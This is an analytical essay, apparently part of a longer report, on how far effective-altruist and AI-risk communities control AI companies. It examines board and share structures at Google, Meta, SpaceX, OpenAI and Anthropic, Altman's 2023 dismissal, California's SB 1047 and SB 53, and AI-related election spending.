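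The best evidence about who prevailed is minutes, emails or other records of what each side wanted, written before anyone knew the result. Famous disputes are a biased sample, since powerful people can often avoid a public fight. With data on enough decisions, researchers can use statistics instead. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared the preferences of average citizens, wealthy citizens and interest groups with what the US government did on 1,779 issues, and found that average citizens had almost no independent effect. Outsiders know what everyone wanted in far fewer major decisions at AI companies, so researchers studying them have to rely on individual cases.

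Nobody can observe what would have happened without a particular person, but earlier plans and comparisons with similar places can help. New Haven's early plans show that clearing Oak Street was not Lee's idea. Domhoff also compared federal spending on urban renewal up to 1972. New Haven received $1,018 per resident, more than twice as much as Newark or Boston, which seems to support Dahl's view that Lee was unusually skilful. But Lee's skill can hardly explain why the rest of Connecticut received $132 per resident, more than Massachusetts ($110) or New York ($70). Prescott Bush's influence might explain it, since he was a senator for Connecticut, sat on the committee that oversaw the programme, and was a trustee of Yale.

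Even when a decision would clearly have been different without someone, that person may have had influence and no control.

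## Who controls the leading AI companies, and do they belong to these communities?

Founders control Google, Meta and SpaceX through shares that carry extra votes. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Anthropic's seven founders share control with an independent trust. Of these companies, Anthropic's decision-makers have the closest ties to the AI-risk communities.

### Google, Meta and SpaceX

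Alphabet, which owns Google, has shares with one vote, ten votes or no votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the ten-vote shares. In 2025 these gave them slightly more than half of all votes, although they owned a much smaller part of the company. If the two agree, they can elect the whole board. Demis Hassabis, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, runs Google DeepMind, but Google has owned it since 2014 and can replace him.

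What little is known about Page's views suggests he doesn't share the communities' fears. Elon Musk has said that he and Page fell out after Page called him a "speciesist" for caring whether machines replaced people. Musk is a rival with a grievance, so this is weak evidence.

Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes at Meta in 2025. He founded Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, who later became effective altruism's largest donor, but in 2017 Zuckerberg called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible". It would be absurd to count him as a member of the movement because of his former business partner, but some arguments about networks come close to doing this.

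Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of SpaceX in February 2026. He already had about 79% of the votes at SpaceX before the merger. His ties are more substantial than Zuckerberg's:

- Funding: in 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety.
- Participation: he spoke at an EA Global conference the same year.
- Shared belief: he has warned for years that AI threatens civilisation, and in 2022 he called Will MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy".

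None of this means that Musk calls himself an effective altruist, and the money went from him to the communities. He can also ignore them without losing anything he needs. Google and Meta pay for most of their AI work from advertising profits, and Musk can draw on SpaceX's revenue and outside investors. Google designs its own AI chips, while Meta and Musk's companies rely heavily on Nvidia's. No donor or organisation in the AI-risk communities supplies enough money or chips to matter to Google, Meta or Musk.

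### OpenAI

Before 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit directors controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Fortune (2026) compares this arrangement to the independent board that Unilever accepted when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest.

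The Foundation's right to appoint and remove the company's directors is separate from its 26% stake, so investors can dilute the stake without taking over the board. A Foundation safety committee can also require the company to hold back a model. But the same people, including chief executive Sam Altman, fill most of the seats on both boards, and the Foundation's directors choose their own successors.

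OpenAI depends on outside capital much more than Google or Meta do. In February 2026, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest a combined $110 billion in it. OpenAI also rents computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, among others. These companies cannot appoint its board, but OpenAI would struggle to train new models if several of them withdrew.

The communities were once represented on OpenAI's board. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, promised OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, became a director. He left in 2021. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, and after he returned four days later, most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). As described in an earlier section, Altman shares beliefs with these communities but does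 not identify as a member.

| Company | Who holds the votes or appoints the board | Main sources of capital and computing power | Controllers' documented ties to the communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Page and Brin, just over half of votes (2025) | Own profits, own chips | None for Page or Brin |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, about 61% of votes (2025) | Own profits, Nvidia | Personal, through Moskovitz |
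| SpaceX (AI division) | Musk, about 79% of votes before the merger with xAI | SpaceX, outside investors, Nvidia | Funding given, some participation, shared belief |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank, Oracle | Altman: shared belief; past funding and a board seat |
| Anthropic | Trust elects four of seven directors; founders have 50.1% of general votes | Public investors, Amazon, Google, Broadcom and other suppliers | Participation, family, past funding, shared belief |

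### The founders of Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

Dario Amodei's ties to effective altruism predate Anthropic. He was among the first fifty people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog and advised Open Philanthropy on AI. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, it disclosed that he shared a house with Karnofsky and that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei later married, and he joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. Torres's claim that Dario Amodei was an early effective altruist is therefore well supported, at least judging by his participation.

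Anthropic's leaders describe themselves differently. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and had the impression it was somewhat outdated. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, quotes Anthropic's share-offering filing as calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The phrase links them to the company's mission without mentioning any movement they came from.

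Daniela Amodei's answer should count as a "no" on self-identification. She is married to one of effective altruism's leading figures, though, and it would be surprising if she knew little about the movement. She also had a commercial reason to keep some distance, because effective altruism had been unpopular since the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was the movement's most famous donor. But people do leave movements, or never feel that they joined, and if a critic treats every denial as dishonest, the claim that someone belongs can't be disproved.

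There is less public evidence about the other five founders. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity in Anthropic. Effective altruists make pledges like this, but rich people with no connection to the movement have made them too.

### The early investors

Anthropic's first investors had closer ties to the communities than its current ones. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety research, led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz also took part. In April 2022 FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, led a second round of $580 million. His companies provided about $500 million of that, or about 71% of the $704 million raised in the two rounds.

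So much money from one movement could have given it control of Anthropic. The founders seem to have guarded against this in Bankman-Fried's case, since Dario Amodei later said he had given him non-voting shares and kept him off the board. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its bankruptcy estate sold its stake of roughly 8% to institutional buyers in 2024, ending any influence that came with it. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives the price as $884 million, but that was for the larger of two sales.

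Tallinn's round carried more formal power. Under an earlier charter, a large enough share of shareholders could change the trust that appoints many of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis on the blog AI Lab Watch, found that one way to reach the threshold required majorities of both the voting stock held by the founders and the shares from that first round. Community-linked investors could therefore have helped to block that route, though the charter allowed another. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy also sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

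Later investors put in far more. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading of the filing by a well-known rationalist writer. The first two rounds made up about 0.5% of that. They mattered a great deal to Anthropic's survival in its first two years, but they give nobody power over the company now.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

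Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This legal status allows directors to forgo profit, but it doesn't determine who the directors are.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds Class T shares, which pay nothing and carry no vote on ordinary shareholder business but allow it to elect directors. The number it could elect was to grow over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

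*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic consults them on changes to its safety policy and sends them reports before it releases a model, but their main power is over who sits on the board. If they thought Dario Amodei was reckless, they would have to elect four directors willing to dismiss him.

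Several details make this harder than it sounds:

- One of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. If somebody withheld it, the trust's directors would be three against three.
- In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats, and the chief executive could break a tie on the board, as the LessWrong user loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, noted. The person most likely to benefit from a tie therefore had the casting vote.
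- Trustees choose new trustees, but they must first notify the board's nominating committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on that committee.
- The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, in Mowshowitz's reading of the filing.

The agreement that governs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not public. A Wall Street Journal report, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), complained that investors were about to buy shares in a company whose most powerful overseer worked under undisclosed terms. People inside effective altruism had made the same objection years earlier. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the EA Forum, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

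The trust began with strong ties to the communities. Its first five trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, and Zach Robinson, who soon became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Jason Matheny had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Neil "Buddy" Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell. The fifth trustee was Kanika Bahl, whose charity had received money on GiveWell's recommendation.

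Only Shah remains, as chair. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other three trustees in October 2026 as Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. Fontaine's think tank has received grants from Open Philanthropy, but a tie between two organisations is weak evidence of his own beliefs.

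The directors the trust has chosen look even less like members of these communities. In October they were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, who worked in the first Trump White House; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. A movement that had captured the trust and wanted to keep it would hardly have picked these people. The trustees may have wanted outsiders because they would be more credible, but in that case they gave up control they could have kept.

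### What the share offering changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. To prepare for this, it asked shareholders to give the founders collective control of most corporate votes, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. The company now has five classes of common stock, which it describes in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

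| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

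Class F is a single share, and issuing more stock does not dilute it. If the founders voted it against a proposal to publish more safety data, the proposal would lose even if every other Class A shareholder supported it and the founders did not vote their own Class A shares. The founders therefore don't need a large stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, by Lichtenberg's account. Since 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, that is roughly 1.4% each, or a tenth in total.

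A majority of the seven founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they don't, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders. While all seven remain, a majority is four, so Dario and Daniela Amodei need at least two other founders to vote with them. This matters for the claim that effective altruists control Anthropic, because the two siblings have the best-documented ties to the movement.

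The offering shifted power from investors to founders. Before it, common shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. The general vote now fills all three seats, and the founders have a majority of that vote. Outside investors therefore lost the one seat they had filled, though they gained a market for their shares. The trust kept its four seats.

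Anthropic's employees now also have a vote on a few protected matters. On Mowshowitz's reading, this gives them a part in any attempt to overrule the trust. It is unknown how they would use the vote. Some of them came to Anthropic from effective altruism, but there is no published count.

### The suppliers

Amazon and Google own far more of Anthropic than its founders do. According to Zinner's figures from the final prospectus, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4% before a final batch of extra shares diluted both slightly. All their stock is Class N, so their combined 28% gives them no general votes.

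Suppliers still have some power over Anthropic. According to Anthropic (2026), seven companies bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the offering: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers loans to help Anthropic pay the rent on it, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock.

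These arrangements commit Anthropic to payments over many years. Zinner puts its contractual commitments at about $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, such as rights over when financing becomes available and what happens if Anthropic fails to pay rent. Zinner adds that these rights are not evidence that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

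The offering made it harder for any single investor to force a decision on Anthropic by refusing money. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales, and Mowshowitz had counted $131 billion in hand a month earlier. Together, these sums would cover more than three times the commitments due in the first year. Google's purchase, for example, turned $10 billion of conditional financing into cash that Google cannot take back.

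But even with enough cash, Anthropic would struggle to replace Google's processors if Google stopped supplying them, because its rivals also want the alternatives. Google would lose a huge customer and damage a company in which it owns more than an eighth. Because each can harm the other, an outright threat is unlikely, but there is plenty of room for quieter bargaining. None of these suppliers belongs to the AI-risk communities by any of the criteria in the first section.

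### The pause commitment

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. This promise did not depend on what competitors did. It helped persuade many people in the AI-risk communities that a leading AI company could be trusted to stop.

Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its revised policy, saying that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It replaced the commitments with separate lists of what it would do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do, along with regular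 public reports on risk.

Anthropic kept to this position in its filing. Mowshowitz reads the company as willing to let outside evaluators work inside it but unwilling to slow down alone. He also finds that its main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The July statement on pacing AI development, which Dario Amodei signed, fits with this because it did not ask any company to stop alone.

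The argument about competitors is reasonable but incomplete. A pause by one company might achieve little, and a promise that its maker would break under pressure may be worse than none, because other people rely on it. But both points were also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Competition then grew fiercer and governments did less than Anthropic had hoped, but continuing also became much more valuable. A company that had lost interest in safety could have given the same explanation, so we cannot tell from the explanation alone why Anthropic changed its mind.

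The trust did not prevent the change, though it did not have its full power at the time. Narasimhan, one of its three directors in October, did not join the board until April 2026, so in February the trust can have filled at most three of its four seats. It is not publicly known whether its directors objected.

People in these communities disagreed about the company's policy change. Karnofsky, who had worked on the new policy, defended it in public, while others considered it a betrayal.

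### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a group of prominent scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They also say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. The Center calls the signatories a "rare coalition" in its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

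The signatories are an odd mix. They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon also signed. Soares wants the world to stop building superintelligence and Verdon wants to speed up, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. More than 1,000 people signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

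Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. These interests are a reason to judge each accusation on its merits, but they do not make the accusations false, and they cannot explain why Soares or the many professors signed.

The accusation about the pledges is accurate in substance, because Anthropic did drop the pause commitment. Calling this quiet is less fair, since Anthropic published the new policy and a founder discussed it with Time. The accusation about lobbying is harder to support. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a California AI safety law that places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which include Anthropic but not most of its smaller rivals. A company can still benefit from rules that bind it, for instance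 if it already meets them and its large competitors do not.

Since 2023, Anthropic's general answer to such criticism has been that powerful AI is coming whether or not the company takes part, and that it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. In the filing, it presents its unusual governance as evidence of its commitment to safety. Critics reply that each new competitor speeds up the race, including one that entered to make it safer. Both claims could be true, and nobody can observe how quickly OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic.

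### Do members control Anthropic, or have its leaders moved away?

If participation is the test of membership, there is a good case that members of these communities control Anthropic. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, a director and one of seven people behind the share that dominates general votes. His sister is the president and chairs the board. The chair of the company's trust used to help run GiveWell. No other leading AI company has anything comparable.

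The case depends on counting past participation as present membership, and it treats several people as one group. The Amodeis need other founders to cast the special share, and the trust's four directors could outvote them on the board. Members also can't easily pass Dahl's test when they want different things. Soares and Karnofsky both belong to the AI-risk communities by most tests, but they took opposite sides over Anthropic in 2026.

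A community does not control a company just because people who came from it do. No conference, forum or charity can dismiss a founder of Anthropic. Tallinn and Moskovitz cannot outvote the Class F share, whatever stake they still hold. If every organisation in effective altruism asked Anthropic to stop training new models, it could refuse without breaking any rule or losing any money it needs.

The alternative explanation is that leading a company and facing competition have separated Anthropic's leaders from the communities they came from. The pause decision fits this well, since Kaplan gave competition as the reason. So do Daniela Amodei's remarks about effective altruism and the mild language of the filing. Mowshowitz complains that in the filing the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety.

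Yet some of this evidence is ambiguous. Lawyers and bankers shape the wording of a share prospectus, and executives may believe things they would not put in one. People in these communities had argued for years that careful developers should stay at the frontier, so a founder could drop the pause commitment without changing any belief he held in 2021. To show that running Anthropic changed Dario Amodei's mind, one would need to know what he thought about a unilateral pause before competitors threatened the company. The 2023 policy is some evidence that he once thought such a pause worth promising.

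Anthropic has also put about 5% of its shares, worth some $70 billion at the offering price, into a fund for public benefit. An ordinary company would have kept that money, which suggests that Anthropic's leaders are not simply doing what investors would want. It does not show that they are following the communities, because the fund's shares carry no general votes, and a founder with no link to effective altruism could have set up the same fund.

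The pause decision does not show that community members prevailed over commercial interests, because the founders and a typical investor would probably have wanted the same outcome. It is some evidence that the communities as a whole cannot hold Anthropic to a promise. The most defensible conclusion is that several people who control Anthropic have real ties to effective altruism, that these ties probably influenced how they designed the company, and that they now exercise their control as owners and managers under pressure from rivals.

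The overlap at the top may also shrink. The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. The trust would then have the most power in Anthropic, and its trustees choose their successors. Of the four trustees in office when Anthropic filed for the offering, only Shah had helped run an organisation closely tied to effective altruism.

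## Who prevailed when the communities and company leaders disagreed?

Three public disputes come close to meeting Robert Dahl's conditions for a test of power, because people with ties to the AI-risk communities and the leaders of AI companies wanted different outcomes. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, but he was back within five days. In 2024 safety advocates got a bill on advanced AI through California's legislature, but the governor vetoed it, and a weaker version became law a year later. In 2025 and 2026 both sides spent heavily on congressional elections, with mixed results.

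### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In the autumn of 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Toner and McCauley had documented ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the launch of her research centre at Georgetown. She joined OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Holden Karnofsky left it. McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. D'Angelo had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, but this is little evidence of D'Angelo's own opinions.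 Sutskever worried about superintelligence but had no known role in the movement.

Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever all voted to dismiss Altman. The board had six members, so a majority required four votes, and Toner and McCauley could not have dismissed him without the other two. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and four votes would not have been enough on a board of nine.

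Events then moved quickly:

- On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. It removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard only shortly before the public did.
- On Sunday, after talks about Altman's return failed, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.
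- On Monday hundreds of employees signed a letter telling the directors to resign. They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which they said had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever was one of them, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
- Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo kept his and was joined by Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

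The departing directors got two concessions. Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. He rejoined the board in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

### Was it a dispute about safety?

Most of the people involved have given a reason for Altman's dismissal other than stopping dangerous AI, though many accounts describe it as an attempt by effective altruists to do that. Shear said that weekend that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. However, the new board had hired WilmerHale, and OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

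Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's.

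In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, and much of its evidence came from Murati. Because Sutskever was a company insider, his testimony makes it hard to describe the dismissal as planned by outsiders from effective altruism.

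The best-supported explanation for Altman's firing is that the directors no longer trusted him. Trust might have mattered less to them at a company with a less dangerous product, such as accounting software. Toner argued that a board responsible for a dangerous technology cannot do its job if the chief executive misinforms it. Sutskever testified that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, which suggests that some of them would have welcomed more cautious leadership.

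### Why the board's authority failed

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and WilmerHale agreed that they had acted within it, but they could not keep OpenAI running without the people and companies who objected. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work at Microsoft. If they had left, the directors would still have controlled OpenAI's charter and some contracts, but the company would have had very few researchers.

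Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the deal in doubt. The directors did little to win the employees over, since they never explained in detail what Altman had done. Sutskever testified that he had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way.

The letter is good evidence that people with similar backgrounds don't always take the same side. Most of the signatories came from fields common among LessWrong respondents, and some had joined OpenAI because they feared advanced AI. Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control superintelligent AI with Sutskever, publicly called on the board to resign. Six months later he left OpenAI for Anthropic, complaining that safety had taken second place to products.

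Nobody has published a count of the effective altruists or rationalists on OpenAI's staff, but at most about 70 employees didn't sign. If 100 employees belonged to these communities, at least about 30 of them must have signed.

The signatures don't show what everyone privately thought. Colleagues could see who had signed, and some employees later told reporters that they had not wanted to work at Microsoft. But the directors could not know how many people were bluffing, and they would have destroyed the company if they had guessed wrong.

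The four directors clearly lost. Their defeat is weaker evidence about the communities as a whole, because only two of the four had close ties to those communities and some of OpenAI's safety researchers wanted Altman back.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. Three organisations sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety's political arm, which came from the AI-risk communities; Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with many harms from AI; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that mostly worked on incomes and monopolies.

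The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire independent auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

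Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up funder Y Combinator. They argued that it would drive AI work out of California, discourage developers from sharing their models openly and interfere in a matter for the federal government. Several Californian Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. The bill's supporters had less money for lobbying but had eminent allies, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Musk also backed it, although he owned an AI company, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in its favour.

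In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. It mainly objected that the state could punish developers for poor safety practices before any harm had happened. Wiener narrowed that power, dropped a planned state agency for advanced AI and removed criminal penalties for lying to it. In August Dario Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that Anthropic was not certain of this. Rogelberg (2026) calls this "tentative support" in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

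Some safety advocates thought Anthropic had weakened the bill for its own benefit. Others thought its letter was the best chance of persuading Newsom. Either way, the changes are a documented case of a company influencing what the communities asked for.

The state Senate had passed the original bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 in August, and the Senate accepted the amendments by more than three to one. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it had not overridden one for more than forty years and did not try.

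It is harder to say why Newsom vetoed the bill. He may have believed his stated reason, feared losing AI companies and their taxes, or wanted to keep the goodwill of rich donors and national Democrats. The companies got the result they wanted, but that alone doesn't show they caused it, because if he disliked the bill himself, he would have vetoed it without hearing from them. His stated reason, that the bill singled out the largest models, looks weaker because the law he signed a year later does the same.

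### What survived in SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics for advice on regulating advanced AI. They included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. Their June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check those disclosures and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to follow much of this advice. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after the veto.

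| | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, law) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | The same, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Required | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
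| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for public computing facilities | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fines | A share of the cost of computing used in training | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 therefore kept most of SB 1047's disclosure requirements and dropped most of its other requirements. This made it much easier for companies to accept, since several leading ones already published safety plans. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz remained critical, but OpenAI and Meta resisted far less than they had in 2024.

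SB 53 is best described as a partial win for the communities. A company can now be penalized for breaking its own published plan, whereas before it could abandon one without legal consequences. But it can also write a plan that is easy to keep, and a $1 million penalty is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. The law would probably not exist without the campaign for SB 1047, because the veto led Newsom to commission the report that SB 53 followed.

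New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 after getting changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Alex Bores, a Democratic state assembly member and a lead sponsor of the act, was by then running for Congress, and some of the richest people in the AI industry were spending money to defeat him.

### Two networks of election money

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws like SB 53. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife were also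 among its largest donors. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* also lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, as a donor. The network had raised more than $125 million by February 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter it. The group consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and super PACs for each party. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts were for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence any candidate's election. Even with that restriction, the gifts can free up other donors' money for the nonprofit to spend on elections.

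Public First Action also received large sums from sources other than Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about three quarters must have come from others.

Both networks therefore had backing from people who run or own leading AI companies. Their contest was partly between the communities and the industry, and partly between Anthropic and a group of OpenAI's leaders and investors.

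### The race in Manhattan

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, promptly congratulated him. By 19 February 2026, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm had responded with $450,000 in support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

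People in the AI-risk communities joined in directly. In April a LessWrong post, *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, asked readers to donate and to talk to voters in the district. It estimated that a $3,500 donation would produce about five extra votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by slightly more than 0.01 percentage points, but still rated this the best donation then available for making AI go well. It recommended that people who valued their time at less than $100 an hour volunteer instead. One reader, who lived in New York only about a fifth of the time, canvassed and found that most people who stopped to talk at length wanted to discuss something else.

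Bores lost the June Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, a fellow assembly member, by about four points with nearly all votes counted (City & State, 2026). Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Rogelberg puts spending in support of Bores at $19 million when other groups are included. The side that favoured regulation therefore lost despite spending about twice as much.

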